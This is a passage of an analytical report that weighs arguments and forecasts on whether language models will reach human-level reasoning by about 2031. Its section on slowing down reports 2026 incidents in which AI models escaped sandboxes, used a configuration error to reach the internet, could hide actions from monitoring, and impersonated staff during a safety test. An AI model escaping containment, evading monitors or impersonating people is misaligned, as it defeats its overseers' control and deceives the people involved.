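Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks work well on cases similar to their training data but become unreliable on others. If he is right, larger models will still make mistakes when a problem departs from the usual pattern. The strong form of this prediction, that models can't solve unfamiliar problems at all, has proved false. Newer models lose less accuracy when researchers alter a problem, and the best ones now solve most of the ARC puzzles that earlier models couldn't.

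Marcus has been closer to the truth about reliability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its Capabilities Index. Similarly, on OpenAI's research tasks, the 80% time horizon barely moved between March and October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

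Marcus's critics can answer that unreliability does not set a limit on progress as long as it keeps shrinking. They can also object that "familiar" has no fixed meaning, so when a model solves a new puzzle, a sceptic can always suppose that the training data contained something similar. Marcus's argument is testable only if sceptics say in advance which tasks count as unfamiliar.

### Can a model do without learning on the job?

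Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his main reasons was that models can't keep learning the way an employee does. This implies they will remain poor substitutes for colleagues until somebody solves the problem.

Models still lack this ability, but they have achieved more without it than one might have expected. In October 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported a post in which Karpathy himself described advanced AI completing in weeks what might have taken top specialists years. He thought most professionals still saw only a modest benefit, while a few were experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". This is compatible with the ability still being missing, because a system can do years' worth of programming without learning anything lasting from it.

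According to Dwarkesh Podcast, AI companies are betting that they can avoid the problem. They train models on millions of checkable tasks, hoping to produce a general skill at solving problems, and expect a long enough context to replace lasting memory. New employees often need six months to become useful, so a model might keep a record of those six months in its context. If that is 1,000 hours of steady typing, the record would be about 3.2 million tokens long, ten times as much as in the 100-hour test discussed earlier. Gemini 1.5 Pro could eventually take in 2 million, though video of the same work would need far more. As in that test, the record's length is probably less of a problem than whether rereading it can improve a model's judgement the way experience improves a person's.

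Patel expects learning on the job to be the next big breakthrough, and complains that companies throw away their most valuable data, the experience models gain in use. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to change how the networks learn. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop. Sutton and Javed have a financial interest in that claim because they founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. The claim also has yet to be demonstrated in a model as large as Astra.

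### What researchers thought in 2025

Many academics shared these doubts. In the AGI chapter of AAAI's March 2025 report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. AAAI surveyed 475 people for the report, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America.

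The wording covers every current approach to AI, not just language models. It also refers to AGI, so someone who expected a model to match people's reasoning in typed conversation could still have answered "unlikely" because it couldn't control a robot.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with physical bodies. If the AGI questions attracted only 31%, or about 147 people, the margin of error would be

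1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 147) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. That wouldn't threaten the majority, but people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which apply explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at the human level. Since then, language models that consist almost entirely of learned weights have solved research-level mathematics problems. But these models also write and run programs, which are symbolic, so whether they contradict the prediction depends on whether the harness, the software around the model, counts as part of the system.

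The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the report's panel found in systems at the time, including poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously, and the lack of a structured memory for past events. Planning has improved greatly since the best models had time horizons of about an hour, but the other two weaknesses remain.

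### Text, chips and money

LeCun says a language model typically learns from 20 trillion tokens. Ten times that would be 200 trillion, and people don't write ten times as much every few years. Developers can partly replace human text with text that models generate, or with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own training material by attempting problems. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because he thinks the world is far more complex than any simulator.

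Good practice problems may also become scarce. Patel points out that a practice task must be easy to repeat as well as easy to check. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have an agent work on each copy. But if a thousand agents practised buying things on Amazon, the company would block them, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour. This may help explain why progress on ordinary computer use has been slow. Tasks without a clear right answer, such as judging a philosophical argument, are even harder to practise this way.

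Money will probably limit growth within the five years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and that its spending quadruples annually. OpenAI's triples. If Anthropic's continued at that rate for five years, it would reach

$40 billion × 4⁵ ≈ $41 trillion

a year, which is more than the whole American economy produces. Even $1 trillion, which the trend reaches around the end of 2028, would be hard for one company to finance. Spending could still keep rising, but not at this rate until 2031.

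Chips are already a constraint. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a shortage soon, mainly for agents that work with long contexts. It predicts that the shortage would raise the price of the best models and move ordinary users to smaller ones. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, and a Turing test needs only one. A shortage would therefore limit how many people can use the best model more than how well it reasons, although it could also slow the experiments that lead to better models.

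### The cost of longer reasoning

Toby Ord, whose half-life model came up earlier, thinks the recent gains from reasoning models will become too expensive to repeat. He compared two curves that OpenAI published for o1 on a mathematics test. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. By that measure, a gain that takes 100 times as much computing per answer would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

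Companies could nevertheless expand reinforcement learning at first without adding much to the total computing used for training, because they had done so little of it. Suppose it uses 1% as much computing as pre-training. Multiplying it by ten then raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.10, an increase of about 9%. Once it uses as much as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord estimates that achieving an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times more of it and about five years of the world's electricity.

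That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to get better answers from more computing, and longer reasoning costs money every time the model is used. In February 2026, Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, since companies could still increase reinforcement learning perhaps a hundredfold. The rapid growth of 2026 is therefore consistent with his prediction. He thought scaling might become about half as important to progress as people had assumed.

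Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) answers that reasoning doesn't stay expensive. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 charged more per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Over a year, that rate gives

3^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 5.2

which is at the low end of Epoch's rough estimate that the cost of a given capability falls between five and ten times a year. At the high end, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that prices for a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on hard benchmarks had required more expensive models.

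Epoch also considers Ord's evidence thin, because OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis and a better training method can make the curve much steeper. In one smaller experiment, a better method more than doubled the slope. But Epoch acknowledges that cheap models can be brittle and may look better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true fall in cost may be smaller.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that some of the extra spending buys more work. If a model once did a task that takes a person one hour for $5, and now does a ten-hour task for $50, the cost per hour of human work replaced hasn't changed. The increase would be unsustainable only if the same one-hour task now cost $50. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't depend on spending more on the same task.

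Falling prices are only a partial answer to Ord's argument, because they make existing abilities cheaper without guaranteeing that new ones will come as quickly as expected. The slowdown he describes is quite plausible, especially if spending also stops quadrupling, but it would have to be severe to rule out large gains by 2031.

### AI that does AI research

AI could offset these limits by improving itself. If models take over designing experiments, writing code and finding cheaper training methods, each generation might help produce the next one sooner. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic was reporting on its own product and used its own models to make the ratings.

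The same company has found no sustained twofold speed-up in its research, and simple arithmetic shows why the two findings are compatible. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

With f at 0.26 and s at 10, research would be about 1.3 times as fast. Even if Claude did its share instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. Doubling the speed would require automating at least half the work. The real effect could be larger if Claude also helps people with their share, or smaller if they spend much of their time checking its results. Karpathy thinks checking is becoming a serious problem, and suggests mathematicians may need a while to get through the 722 manuscripts an OpenAI model produced.

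A faster pace still isn't a self-sustaining one. Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research as the previous one. If a doubling makes research only 1.3 times as fast, the next takes

2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.5

times as long. The loop accelerates by itself only if each doubling makes research more than twice as fast. Until then, rapid progress depends on companies adding more chips and researchers. A September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham of METR likewise found that these feedback loops weren't yet self-sustaining.

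Researchers disagree about how soon that could change. Patel's discussion with John Schulman and two other researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is subtitled "We're nowhere near the ceiling." Arvind Narayanan of Princeton also takes self-improvement seriously, but in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he argues that no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is about jobs, which depend on much more than ability, so a laboratory breakthrough could still produce a model that passes an expert's test long before it changed most workplaces.

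### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow down, and in 2026 some did after their models escaped control. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

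OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

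OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Not all progress stopped on those days, but if it had, the loss would be 1.4% of a five-year period. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 25-day delay would make it about 13% shorter than without the delay.

A coordinated slowdown could matter much more. In September, Amodei called on the industry to pace its development and proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. LeCun rejected the reasoning behind Amodei's appeal, and President Trump said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

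By early December, these calls hadn't produced a general halt. OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and Epoch had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. In late November, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo were still discussing what a sensible plan would be in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if safety will require a global treaty.

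Further incidents could bring longer pauses. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. The same month, agents in an outside company's safety test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff.

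### Delay or dead end?

Shortages of chips, electricity and money can only delay progress with the present design, because a model that is too expensive in 2029 may be affordable in 2033. Pauses also only delay it, unless governments make them permanent. But a long enough delay would prevent success by 2031 just as a permanent obstacle would. A shortage of text might only delay progress too, but it would be a lasting obstacle if neither generated text nor practice problems could replace human writing.

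The problems LeCun and Karpathy raise could stop progress with this design altogether. If a model can't understand the world without a different kind of learning, or can't acquire a skill without changing its weights, adding more chips won't help. The evidence against LeCun's objection is fairly strong for reasoning in text. The need for lasting learning remains an open question, because nobody has tested whether a very long context can replace months of practice. The errors Marcus points to would only slow progress if they keep becoming rarer, but would stop it if they level off above the human rate.

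Developers might overcome a real limit by adding something new, but the result may no longer be a "current language model". Notes and longer contexts shouldn't disqualify it, since today's systems already use both. New training methods shouldn't either, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems transformed these models after 2023 and people still call them language models. But a system that replaced text prediction with JEPA would be a different design.

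Models that learn on the job are hard to classify. A company could retrain a model every night on the day's work using ordinary methods, but the model would count as a new kind of system if the criterion is whether weights change with use. If such a model passed an expert's long test in 2031, Karpathy would have been right that something was missing, though adding it took less than the decade he expected.

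## What do forecasters expect by about 2031?

Published forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to about 2050, mainly because they concern different events, from passing as human in a chat to outperforming nearly all professionals. The forecast closest to this report's question is for a two-hour Turing test with expert judges. In October 2025 its median was May 2029, so forecasters thought a machine was as likely to pass before that date as after it.

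### The forecasts side by side

Several of the dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. Its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers the expert test. Barnett (2020) asked the site's users about Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, shows odds on the same bet in *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

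Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews several other groups, including thousands of AI researchers whom Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI.

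| Event | Who forecast it, and when | Median date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI": one system passes a short Turing test and several other tests that a typical graduate would find easy | About 1,800 Metaculus users, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software | Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
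| A machine passes a long Turing test with expert judges | 175 Metaculus users, October 2025 | May 2029 |
| Kurzweil wins his bet by the end of 2029 | 525 Metaculus users, October 2025 | 85% |
| The same | Manifold traders, November 2025 | 52% to 55% |
| "First general AI system": passes a two-hour Turing test and other tests, and can control a robot | About 1,900 Metaculus users, October 2026 | November 2030 |
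| Machines do every task better or more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Expert panel, April to May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The last definition is far more demanding than the claim about 2031, because a model that reasoned exactly like an ordinary accountant would not meet it. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

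The panel's 2050 also leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2039 if it comes before 2100. Multiplying these gives roughly

0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2039, and 40% by 2050. (This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give any particular expert's view.)

The wording of a question can also shift forecasts by decades, even when the same people answer. The AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. 80,000 Hours finds the gap puzzling, since an occupation is just a set of tasks.

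Definitions explain only some of the disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered identical questions. About half of the total variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How close is the closest forecast?

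In the expert test, each machine talks to the judges for at least two hours. The judges and human witnesses all know how current AI systems tend to fail, and they try to stop the machine from passing. But the pass mark is low, because the machine needs only half of the judges to rate it as more human than 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, it would pass even if half of the judges ranked it fifth out of six and the rest ranked it last.

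Suppose three judges can't tell the six candidates apart and rank them at random. Each judge then places the machine above at least one person with probability 5/6, and at least two of the three judges do so with probability

(5/6)³ + 3 × (5/6)² × (1/6) ≈ 93%

The corresponding figure for Kurzweil's bet is only about 56%. The Metaculus test therefore has tougher questioning but more lenient scoring, and a machine could pass it even if experts usually recognised it as a machine.

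Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of a pass by May 2029 and 75% by October 2033, which is 53 months later. The end of 2031 comes 32 months after the first date, so a straight line between the two gives

50% + 25% × (32 ÷ 53) ≈ 65%

by the end of 2031. That forecast is more than a year old, and the true median may since have moved earlier. The "first general AI system", whose definition includes a similar test, was expected in June 2033 at that time but in November 2030 a year later. Anyone who expects a system to meet the whole definition by then should expect one to pass the Turing test no later.

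Even an up-to-date figure would only partly answer the reasoning question. The judges are AI experts, who may look for a chatbot's habits instead of setting hard problems, and two hours is too short to test lasting learning. The forecast also depends on someone running the test and publishing the result, so a model could reason well enough in 2030 without anyone demonstrating it.

### What a lost bet would show

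Kurzweil may lose his bet for reasons unrelated to how well machines reason. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal rules. Companies generally train their assistants not to claim to be human, and an assistant that admits it is an AI can't pass the test, however well it reasons.

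For a machine that has to reason well in order to pass, the chance of a win is

P(win) = P(it can reason well enough) × P(it passes, if it can)

Someone might put the probability that a machine can reason well enough at 80%, and the probability that it wins if it can at 65%. That gives a 52% chance of winning, the lower of Manifold's two prices. The 48% chance of losing would include 28 percentage points where the machine could reason well enough but lost anyway. A loss would then be slightly more likely to come from honesty, odd habits or the lack of a proper test than from poor reasoning.

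A capable machine might also fail because it overestimates people. Gans (2025) argues in *Capability Inversion* that if an AI greatly overestimates people's ability in even one area, it can't reliably pass a test designed to exploit this. For example, a model might assume that most people can multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and expose itself by answering correctly. Gans thinks such misjudgements may last, partly because it is hard to learn how people fail from examples of their successes.

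The objection about honesty is weaker than the trader suggests, because models have already posed as people when researchers told them to. Somebody who wants to win the bet can probably find a model that will pretend to be human. It is less certain that anyone will spend the time and money to prepare one for a two-hour interview, since there is little commercial reason to. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* similarly suggests that people might still be able to recognise an AI long after it had transformed the economy.

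### Forecasts of passing tests

Turing's forecast for about 2000 came true only with the language models of about 2024. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open.

On 1 March 2024, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, made a forecast that people often shorten to "AGI in five years". Somebody at a Stanford forum asked him how long it would take to create computers that think like humans, and he said it depended on the definition (Nellis, 2024, *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*). If someone made a list of every test they could imagine, he guessed that in five years "we'll do well on every single one". He said AGI might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how the human mind works. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (SIEPR, 2024), the host institute's account, adds that he wasn't sure whether AI would be able to mimic the human mind.

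Huang therefore predicted high test scores by March 2029, not reasoning indistinguishable from a person's. His prediction has held up well so far, since models have gone from failing specialist medical exams to solving nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. But "every single test" would include tests of remembering last week's work, and models have improved far less on those.

### Forecasts that came true early

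Experts have often underestimated AI on well-defined tests. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. The AI researchers in Grace's 2022 survey expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, but it could arguably do so by 2023.

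In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth experts expected by December had happened by May.

People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X, with the results at the end of 2025.

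| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

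Half of these people expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and they forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected this later. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter, so forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't show whose date for AGI is better.

### Forecasts that receded

Forecasts of broader events have sometimes been too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that by July 2023 the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the site's users had expected in early 2020. The question was still unresolved when that month ended. The later medians come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and its updates.

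| Date of forecast | Median date | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the date moved back by as much time as had passed. It then jumped forward by more than nine months in the four months that included GPT-6 Astra's release. The expert Turing test had receded too, from December 2028 in early 2025 to May 2029 that October, according to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*

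Individual forecasters show the same pattern. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), forecasters generally moved their AGI dates earlier during 2023 and 2024 and later during 2025, and everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If forecasts swing with the latest models, a forecast made just after an impressive release is probably less reliable than it seems.

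### How much weight each group deserves

For the next two or three years, models based on measured trends deserve the most weight, because anyone can check their assumptions. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published a simple one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

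5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. If the present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's employees reported, the wait is 13 months. At 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, it is 44 months and ends in April 2030. Even a large error in the starting value leaves the date before 2031, as long as the doubling continues.

The group found similar dates using revenue and METR's time horizons, but it admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen estimates that fit their existing views. Events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, lowered this to 60% to allow for what the model leaves out. All of these forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible,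 so they would be too early if governments slowed it down. An automated coder might still be worse than a person at judging a philosophical argument.

Staff at AI companies see new models before anyone else, so what they say about the coming months is worth taking seriously. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but that they are too optimistic and have a reason to exaggerate. Their dates for AGI are best treated as at least a few years too early.

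Metaculus users have a good record of forecasting near-term political and economic events, but that record may not carry over to forecasts about a new kind of machine. They also tend to be unusually interested in AI. Their median date for the first general AI system moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026, so the exact year deserves little weight. Dates shown by prediction markets can also mislead. A trader noticed that Manifold displayed 2031 as the expected year for a high-quality Turing test, even though 62% of the probability fell between 2025 and 2029. The site was showing the average, which a few very late dates can raise by years.

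Expert panels are the best guide to how widely informed people disagree, but they have repeatedly forecast test scores that were too low. This is a reason to expect a model to pass a Turing test sooner than they predict. The case for moving up their 2050 date is weaker, because outperforming top professionals in every office job takes much more than high test scores. The panel also forecasts when most of its own members will agree that AGI exists, and they may take years to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the institute for presenting answers to an earlier question of this kind as the experts' own probabilities, and the institute corrected its report.
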